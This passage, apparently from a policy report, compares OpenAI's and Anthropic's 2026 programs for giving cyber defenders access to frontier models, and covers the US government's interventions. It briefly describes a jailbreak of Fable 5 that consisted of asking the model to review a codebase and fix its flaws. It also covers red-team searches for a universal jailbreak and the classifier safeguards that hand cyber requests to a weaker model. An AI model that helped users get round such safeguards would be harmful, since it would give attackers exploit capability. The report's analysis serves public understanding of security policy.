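The argument also depends on defenders turning access into fixes, and there is good evidence that a large software maker can do this within weeks. In a two-week collaboration with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After it gained access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April alone, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But Mozilla has its own security engineers and can update its users' browsers itself, and it got the model from a company that was restricting access to it.

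OpenAI's experience with its own systems suggests that the work involved is more than a water utility with one IT employee could do. *Defense Factory* describes a security drive in which OpenAI mobilized more than 250 people, covered more than 100 service areas, and worked as urgently as if it were responding to a break-in. Its teams resolved 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day. They also had to sort out duplicates, which made up 37% of the findings, and find an owner for each problem. OpenAI adds that a finding marked as complete has not necessarily been independently checked after the fix.

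When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, often before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required a user only to visit a malicious page. In a similar test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

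An organization that is slow to install updates may therefore be in more danger after someone else finds and fixes a flaw. The developer jyn thinks frontier models now make it possible to find and repair flaws across the industry in time, but says deploying the fixes is the hard part that remains. OpenAI's claim is much weaker for the hospitals and towns that run other people's software than for the companies that write it.

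### Why a short lead might favor holding back

The short lead can also support the case for caution. If open-weight models follow within about half a year, every new frontier model brings forward the day when attackers have the same skills, and a slower pace would give defenders more time to repair old systems. It may also be better to restrict access further and concentrate on the few companies, such as Mozilla, whose fixes reach the most people, instead of taking the time to vet thousands of smaller users.

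In the plan, OpenAI replies that attackers will not wait. A company that withholds its own model does not slow Z.ai, and it leaves defenders less time to prepare. If the lead is six months, each month of delay uses up a sixth of it. OpenAI had also said on April 14 that people were already getting more out of existing models by giving them more computing power and better supporting software, so safeguards could not wait until models reached a single future threshold.

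This argument is a good answer to anyone who wants one company to withhold an existing model from defenders. It is less convincing against a joint slowdown by the leading labs, because the plan warns that foreign competitors will quickly copy what those labs achieve. By October OpenAI had partly accepted this objection. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* pairs equipping defenders with "pacing the frontier" through collective action by the labs and government measures, but leaves the concrete proposals for later. As for concentrating on the companies with the widest reach, the plan already gives them priority within TAC.

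The case for restricting access to a model weakens once open-weight models catch up. Uren (2026) argued on Lawfare in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos Preview moot. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's vetting. Refusing a model to an unverified user prevents little harm when anyone can download a comparable one, so the controls in controlled acceleration are most useful while open-weight models are still behind.

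### How the claim became the "defender's window"

The April plan mentioned "a limited window of time" once, on its closing page. On August 10, OpenAI put the idea in the headline of a post about its cyber defense offering, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Later that month, the company's co-founder Greg Brockman named the idea in *The Defender’s Window*, where he wrote that open-weight models were only a few months behind on security. He expected the next one, due at the end of August, to accelerate the threat significantly. He linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it in the text, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* pointed out.

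OpenAI soon used the phrase often. It appeared in an open letter that OpenAI and more than 100 other companies issued on August 27, as the title of a keynote on September 3, and in OpenAI's offer to water, power and local government defenders that month. The October 21 blueprint that mentions pacing defines the window as a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI describes that blueprint as building on the April plan.

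The claim later became more specific. The plan described the United States and its allies as holding the lead, with open models among several ways they might lose it. By August, Brockman pointed to one open-weight model with a release date. OpenAI has never said how long the window is. Its *Defense Factory* page draws the window as the gap between organizations' existing defenses and the capabilities of widely available models, and notes that the curves are neither measurements nor forecasts. In that drawing, a hospital that has not yet used its access has no window, even if the newest model is far ahead.

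OpenAI also has not said what would show that the window had closed. In October it wrote that defenders still had time before advanced offensive skills became widely available. Three weeks earlier, Fasano and colleagues had written that models with skills like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that anyone could download one. If they were right, the window OpenAI described in April had already closed, and the one it described in October was for the next level of skill.

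## Anthropic's case for a short list of users

Anthropic also expected the lead over attackers to be short, but it concluded that few people should use its strongest model in the meantime. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, which Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) called a "handpicked group of tech and cybersecurity companies".

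### What Mythos Preview could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not explicitly train to find or exploit flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute its security skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. They gave the model a program and a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability, then let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. It found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

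One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked where a reported stretch ended but not where it began. An attacker could claim a starting point so far away that the arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

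The larger advance was in building exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, found a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked it to produce an exploit overnight and had a complete, working one by morning. This result matters most to the question of who should have access, since it suggests a malicious user would no longer need much expertise.

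Outsiders could check little of this at first, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would later prove it already had those details. But the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found an improvement over earlier models. Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten runs, and no earlier model had completed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*.

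GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, completed the same attack in two of ten runs. With so few runs, the difference between the two models' results could easily be chance. So although Anthropic could control access to its own model, it was only briefly the only company with such a model.

### Why a short list might protect more people

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers and which are now a standard way to protect open-source software. In the short term, though, they think attackers could gain more if AI companies release models carelessly, and they wanted the most important systems to get a head start. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, agreed. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s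 new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, he said Glasswing was "really necessary" because open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

Anthropic started with a few organizations because they maintain software nearly everyone uses. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows or Mozilla fixes one in Firefox, the fix protects people who have never heard of Mythos Preview. In its May update, Anthropic estimated that its partners' fixes benefit billions of people.

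The risk, however, grows with the number of users. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the greatest danger comes from direct access to a model, where a malicious user can try to steer it toward harm. An honest member organization also adds some risk, because someone could steal an employee's login or a government could force the organization to share its access.

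Together these claims make a good case for starting small. Each new member probably adds less benefit as the list moves from the makers of operating systems to companies with fewer customers, while the risk each one adds may not fall. But the case depends on users installing the fixes, since a fix at the source protects a hospital only once the hospital has installed it. The Firefox and Windows experiments showed that attackers can work backwards from a published fix, and Anthropic found that even its public models could do this with their safeguards turned off.

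### How Anthropic chose and bound the members

Reports of the group's size in April ranged from about 40 to about 50 organizations. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to "over 40 additional organizations". The total was slightly more than 50, which Anthropic later rounded to 50. Axios reported around 40 organizations, including at least two in the federal government, and probably left out the launch partners.

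The published list was incomplete. JPMorganChase was the only major bank on it, but Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* mentions reports that four others were testing the model at the urging of US officials. Three of them, Bank of America, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, also supported OpenAI's program. If the reports are right, at least eight of OpenAI's 17 supporters had access to Mythos Preview.

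Anthropic looked for organizations whose software or infrastructure the world depends on, and for which a successful attack would be catastrophic. These organizations could use the model to find flaws in their own code and in open-source code, test binaries, secure devices and run penetration tests. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

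Members were to share with each other what they learned "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Some politicians thought the arrangement was too secretive. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote in a letter that no organization should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, according to Tech Brew.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

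By May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs of all kinds, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

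It gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Carefully assessed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (some on the model's rating alone) | 530 |
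| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing: AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity* (2026). Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some unannounced fixes, but admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers asked it to slow down.

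Lack of access to the best model evidently did not hold these projects back. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code with Claude Security, a scanning tool that ran on a weaker, publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to repair their own code at once, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The severity of those 2,100 flaws is unknown, so the comparison is rough. Still, it weakens both companies' arguments about access to the newest model, because many defenders could do a lot with an older one.

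### The small utility

OpenAI objects that a list like Glasswing's leaves out the local water utility. The plan says the greatest public benefit will come from raising security across society, not from "helping a handful of chosen users". In April, Anthropic essentially answered that the utility would benefit when its suppliers fixed their products. That is reasonable for faults in Windows, but it doesn't cover a badly configured network or a control system whose maker is not on the list.

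Anthropic moved further toward wider access in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2. It added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among them. The new members still had to be large or widely relied upon. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people, far more than a town's water utility serves. But it also wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools, which is close to OpenAI's view.

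In August, Anthropic replied more directly to the concern about small operators. It argued that teams defending hospitals and utilities already use commercial security products, so the fastest way to help them was to put its newer model, Mythos 5, inside those products. Users would receive a suggested patch or an alert but could not ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also opened Mythos 5 scans to business customers of Claude Security and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

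This is close to the plan's idea of using intermediaries, so for small operators the two companies differ more over how soon security vendors may build on the model than over who should hold it. OpenAI allowed this first, through its partner program in late June. In October, Anthropic was still not reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). By December it accepted them for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model.

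### The two programs in the spring of 2026

| | Trusted Access for Cyber | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Individuals who verify their identity, businesses and security teams; stricter proof for the most permissive models | Organizations that maintain critical software or infrastructure; open-source maintainers may apply through another program |
| Who decides | OpenAI, partly by an online identity check | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government for the June expansion |
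| What users may do | Find flaws, study malware and write exploits for authorized work; the highest tiers may also test exploits on live systems | Find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software, test binaries and run penetration tests |
| What the company monitors | Requests, through classifiers and later review; it may restrict customers who keep no records with OpenAI | From June 9, all traffic on Mythos-class models, which Anthropic stores for 30 days |

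TechInformed described Glasswing as a more restrictive version of the same gated access, and the table largely supports this. In both programs, a private company decides who may use its best tools for defense. The practical difference was that a security professional could apply to TAC online, whereas organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

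### From a closed model to closed permissions

On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. A week earlier, it had written that it did not have strong enough safeguards for such a release and knew of no other developer that did. It seems to have been able to release the model by accepting safeguards that were strong but imprecise. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a cybersecurity request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes affect harmless work.

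In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, though nobody tried to evade them. Outside testers then spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief trial.

Glasswing members got Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. From then on, Anthropic restricted who could use the model without those safeguards, rather than who could use the model at all. OpenAI had taken the same approach with TAC since February. A suspension of both Anthropic models in June interrupted this arrangement, but Anthropic kept it for later versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2, both current in December, as one underlying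 model.

On October 6, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers, each covering its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

- Defense Access is for malware analysis, incident response and checking vulnerabilities. Individuals and organizations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorized penetration testing. It is open only to organizations, for up to 75 users each, and requires evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report.
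- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each organization together with the US government. Glasswing members moved into this tier.

Anyone can still use the public models to review code, find flaws in their own source code and patch known problems. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things. By default it stores members' data and lets people review automated warnings, although some customers are exempt. It can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies, wording that also appears in OpenAI's contract.

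A small water utility can therefore apply to Anthropic directly, and Anthropic says Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators. The utility must use multi-factor login, which must be phishing-resistant from December 15. OpenAI has also moved toward Anthropic's practice by limiting the first release of GPT-6 Cyber.

The programs still differ in who can use their most permissive models. OpenAI has let some individuals use them, while Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might repurpose the model or pass its capabilities on. OpenAI's terms for government missions let contractors take part.

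## The government's part in deciding access and coordinating defense

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how many people should have access to their strongest security models, but in both programs the company decides. A third position, which OpenAI partly accepts, is that an elected government should decide. Gold reported that Baker, who did not want OpenAI to be the sole judge of access, also told CNN that the company would "take some guidance from the White House" on how AI companies should act. OpenAI would still make the final decision. During 2026 the Trump administration went further. It objected to Anthropic's choices and then, in June, overruled them.

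### Why a government might choose better or worse than a company

One argument for government control is that people harmed by a decision about access can vote out a government but have no say over whom a company like OpenAI admits. If a criminal uses a permissive model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer from an AI company's decision, though most of them never dealt with that company. A government also has intelligence about foreign hackers that companies lack, and it can set one rule for the whole industry. Without such a rule, an applicant whom one company turns away can try another, so the least careful company in effect sets the standard. Companies also have a financial incentive to admit users.

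But the government is also a customer for these models, with its own projects and quarrels. Its mistakes can take a tool away from a whole industry rather than only one company's users. An American order also has no force over Chinese open-weight models that anyone can already download. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies may focus on pleasing officials rather than customers.

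How the government decides matters a great deal. A statute could set public criteria and let companies appeal decisions they disagreed with. In 2026, appointed officials instead acted through a contract dispute, a private objection and an export control letter, so the year's events are better evidence about executive discretion than about democratic control.

### From the Pentagon's label to the June order

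The administration's first dispute with Anthropic concerned military use of its models, not access to them for cyber defense. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and contract talks broke down. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the United States usually reserves for foreign adversaries, as Wingrove and Metz recount in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The dispute continued after a court injunction. In early June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition to change the label, according to Fortune (2026), and the court battle was still unresolved. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* mentions continuing legal tensions in September.

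Other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's label. The National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview in April, and the White House was working on an executive action that would let agencies get around the label. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives great power to whichever agency negotiates the contract. That agency's position becomes the administration's policy by default, and agencies that dislike the result then look for exceptions.

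In the same week that OpenAI published its plan, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 organizations to the roughly 50 that had access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports two reasons. One was the risk of misuse, which had some basis because a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access on the day Anthropic announced the model. The other was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve about 120 organizations without slowing the government's own use.

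The second reason shows the difficulty of letting one customer choose the others. A hospital supplier and the NSA would be competing for the same machines, and the government, which includes the NSA, would decide who got them. Anthropic denied that computing capacity was limited. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was talking with the government about bringing in more organizations. The published reply did not address misuse. The objection may have delayed the expansion, but on June 2, after consulting the government, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, twice as many as first proposed.

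On April 30, the day after OpenAI published the plan, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and major banks met the national cyber director at the White House to discuss AI and cybersecurity. Officials were also consulting companies that week on the draft executive action. The government was therefore already working on rules and coordination when OpenAI proposed them, and the plan probably had little influence on what followed.

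What came next was nearly an order in May. The White House had invited leading AI executives and then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed an almost identical text on June 2. The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
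2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above it and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those early partners together.

The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Choosing partners jointly is close to what Baker offered in April. The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But that clause did not limit the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

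### The June 12 directive

On June 12, the government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had released the models three days earlier. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls for this kind of purpose. The government had not published the directive when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so the most detailed account of the government's reasons comes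 from Anthropic, the company it restricted.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match the skill shown. The technique came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

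If Anthropic described the technique accurately, the government treated something defenders do every day as a national security problem. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the finding look minor, and the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress toward a much broader jailbreak of Fable 5. Officials may have feared what the technique could lead to, but they did not make that case publicly.

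Even if the fear was justified, the directive was poorly targeted because it restricted access by nationality, which is a weak indicator of intent. Its terms would have cut off a Canadian engineer defending an American hospital but not an American criminal.

On June 14, more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google, Adobe and Zoom, asked the administration to lift the ban. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden, told Bloomberg Government that the halt left less time to build defenses. AI companies submit models for government testing voluntarily, and an anonymous legal expert said that in the longer term they have less reason to do so if a result they consider wrong can take a product off the market.

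The government eased the controls in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. But it was unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), so other developers could learn little from the case about how to avoid similar controls.

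Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. An approval that a company needs before it can sell a product is effectively a license, and the June 2 order had stated that it was not meant to create one.

On June 26, OpenAI said it would release GPT-5.6 first to selected partners whom the government had approved, because the administration had asked it to. It planned wider access in the following weeks. Two months earlier, the plan had rejected limiting models to "a very small number of approved partners". OpenAI put Baker's promise to take guidance ahead of that principle, at least for a while.

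Even after the episode, Anthropic repeated in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is the most defensible version of the third position, because it would give a public authority the final decision while protecting companies and their users from decisions that nobody has to explain. The administration's case-by-case interventions did not amount to such a process.

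### What became of the coordination pillar

In the plan's second pillar, OpenAI asked the government to help with coordination, not to make decisions about access. Some of what OpenAI wanted existed by December 2026, but seldom in the form it had described.

OpenAI wanted a shared threat model to guide decisions about access and safeguards. Governments and AI companies came to agree that the danger was near. In June the Five Eyes partners warned that the timeline for AI-enabled attacks was "not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. That supports OpenAI's sense of urgency. But the June dispute showed that governments and companies were far apart on access and safeguards. They disagreed on whether one narrow jailbreak was a reason to withdraw a model. The NSA's classified test could give them a common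 threshold, but only those with access to its results could tell whether a company had met it.

The government did answer one related request, for help choosing priorities. The June order singles out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help obtaining AI security tools.

OpenAI had asked for faster sharing of intelligence about attackers, but the clearest public progress was in sharing information about software vulnerabilities. On July 15, security agencies from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, together with Japan's computer emergency response center, issued guidance on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, according to Inside Privacy. Anthropic had also committed to giving federal officials advance access to threat intelligence, which helps the government, but OpenAI had asked for information to flow in both directions.

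Gold Eagle, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, is the closest thing to the real-time hub in the plan, but it has a different job. The June order required the Treasury and other agencies to form the clearinghouse within 30 days. The White House announced it on July 14 and said it was already operating. The table draws on the White House's announcement (2026), SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

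| | The hub OpenAI proposed | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Share threat information and put urgent fixes in place in real time | Collect reports of software flaws, coordinate scans to verify them, and set priorities for patching |
| Who runs it | Government, with no agency named | The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA |
| Who takes part | AI companies, cloud providers and others | Open-source organizations and infrastructure companies, unnamed at launch; SC Media expected Anthropic to join |
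| Power over companies | Not stated | Mainly coordinates; does not direct them to fix flaws |

If a criminal group were attacking banks from rented cloud servers, OpenAI's hub would help the cloud company and the AI labs find and block the group, while Gold Eagle would help the banks' software suppliers repair the flaw the group was using. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes Gold Eagle's purpose more broadly, as sharing information about AI cyber threats, but the tasks in the official announcement mostly concern software flaws.

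Gold Eagle addresses a real problem, since AI scans had already swamped open-source maintainers with vulnerability reports. A clearinghouse that removes duplicates and ranks the rest could save defenders a lot of work. It is hard to tell whether Gold Eagle did this, because the White House claimed unprecedented speed and scale in its announcement but gave no figures. At launch, it was also unclear who would run the program day to day or how it would protect a store of unpatched flaws, which would be very valuable to an attacker. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

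In October Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, had no visible part in it, as Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The new body fits poorly with OpenAI's plan, which had counted on CISA-supported programs to reach small operators and had asked to use existing channels.

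OpenAI proposed that labs share information through the Frontier Model Forum. This is the hardest item in the plan to check, since a lab that warns a competitor about a suspicious account has good reasons not to announce it. Most of the cooperation that became public took place outside the Forum. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced on its *Newsroom* page a proposal, made with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, for a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks. If regulators adopted such a scale, a narrow jailbreak would be less likely to cause another shutdown. But OpenAI would not learn from the scale that an attacker it had banned was now using Claude, which is the kind of information the plan meant labs to share.

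### The August letter

On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter on cyber defense. The signatories included telecoms and financial firms, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, included in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread "in the coming months".

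The letter asks governments to strengthen existing channels for sharing intelligence, pay for defense at essential services that lack staff or money, "impose costs on attackers", and speed up the expansion of trusted access programs. It asks AI companies to provide access, training and "significant funding". Most of this repeats the plan's second pillar and its case for reaching small operators, but the appeal for public money is more explicit than anything in the plan.

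Anthropic's signature is probably the most interesting, because less than five months after starting Glasswing with a short access list, the company joined OpenAI in calling for broader access to defensive tools. The letter leans toward letting companies decide who gets access. It calls for governments to help expand access programs, but it does not propose that they set the admission criteria or review refusals.

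TechInformed points out that the letter sets no deadlines, binding requirements or amounts of money. A company could sign it and change nothing, and no one could show that it had broken its word. The letter is therefore very weak evidence that anyone had begun to coordinate, although it is good evidence that the industry agreed on the problem.

### The December statement on cryptography

Stronger evidence of coordination came on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a normal software patch cannot remove them. Users have to switch to methods based on different mathematics, in this case the post-quantum standards from the US standards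 agency NIST. The companies wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. In an announcement on December 2, the NSA referred to the discoveries and urged a faster move to the new standards. Both companies also brought forward their own move, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

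This is close to the cooperation OpenAI asked for in April. Two rivals and the government shared dangerous information and gave defenders a specific task before attackers had the details. But the statement describes direct contact with the government and mentions neither Gold Eagle nor the Frontier Model Forum. The cooperation may have worked because very few parties were involved and both companies wanted the same outcome, which was not true of the dispute over Fable 5.

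The companies also restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop similar attacks. Even OpenAI, which argues for getting advanced tools to defenders quickly, evidently thought some discoveries should stay within a small group while everyone else replaces what is broken.

According to the statement, the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this because the companies are not publishing exact discovery dates. The coordination went less smoothly in public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the two companies tried to calm them.

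## How the press and security specialists received the plan

Several news outlets covered the plan in its first weeks, but few examined it closely. The articles by Gold at CNN and in Nextgov, Help Net Security, Infosecurity Magazine and TechInformed quote no one outside OpenAI on the plan's merits. None includes comment from a hospital, a water utility or a state or local security chief, although OpenAI's main promises concerned groups like these.

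### The first reports

Gold interviewed Baker and presented the expansion of TAC as an exclusive. She called it "a sharp contrast" to Anthropic's approach and linked it to a wider split between AI companies that innovate as fast as they can and those that worry more about social harm. In April, the companies did differ in numbers, with OpenAI aiming for thousands of individual users and Anthropic having admitted about 50 organizations. Their methods were more alike, because both vetted users before giving them access to the least restricted models. By June 9, Axios described the two companies as converging on "selective access".

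The news was also less exclusive than CNN suggested. A week earlier, Axios had reported that government applicants were already going through TAC's vetting and that OpenAI was working with state governments. Gold's article added news of the extension to local offices and Baker's explanation of it.

Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that OpenAI had not said which governments it would include, and inferred from a reference to the United States and its allies that American agencies might come first. The magazine could have been more definite, since the plan relies on CISA's programs and leaves allies for later.

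Infosecurity Magazine also linked the plan to Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration, under a subheading about OpenAI seeking closer government ties. Nextgov's article gives this reading some support, reporting that the State Department had replaced Claude with an OpenAI model in its internal AI system. The quarrel may well have made officials more receptive to OpenAI, but it doesn't explain the origin of TAC, which OpenAI launched in February, before the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March.

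Nextgov and Help Net Security mostly relayed OpenAI's text. Nextgov published OpenAI's statement criticizing those who would restrict these skills to "a very small group of approved partners", but did not include a response from Anthropic.

Besides Infosecurity Magazine's misdating of GPT-5.4-Cyber, which came out two weeks before the plan, the coverage contains a few errors:

| Article | What it got wrong | Correction |
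|---|---|---|
| Infosecurity Magazine | Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities would join TAC themselves | OpenAI intended to reach them through intermediaries |
| Gold (headline) | OpenAI wanted its "most powerful model" at all levels of government | The plan names no model and gives different users different levels of access |
| Nextgov | GPT-5.5-Cyber was for the federal government and "its" critical cyber defenders | Altman also wrote of securing companies and infrastructure |
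| Help Net Security | Baker was the speaker of passages from throughout the plan | She signed only the introduction |

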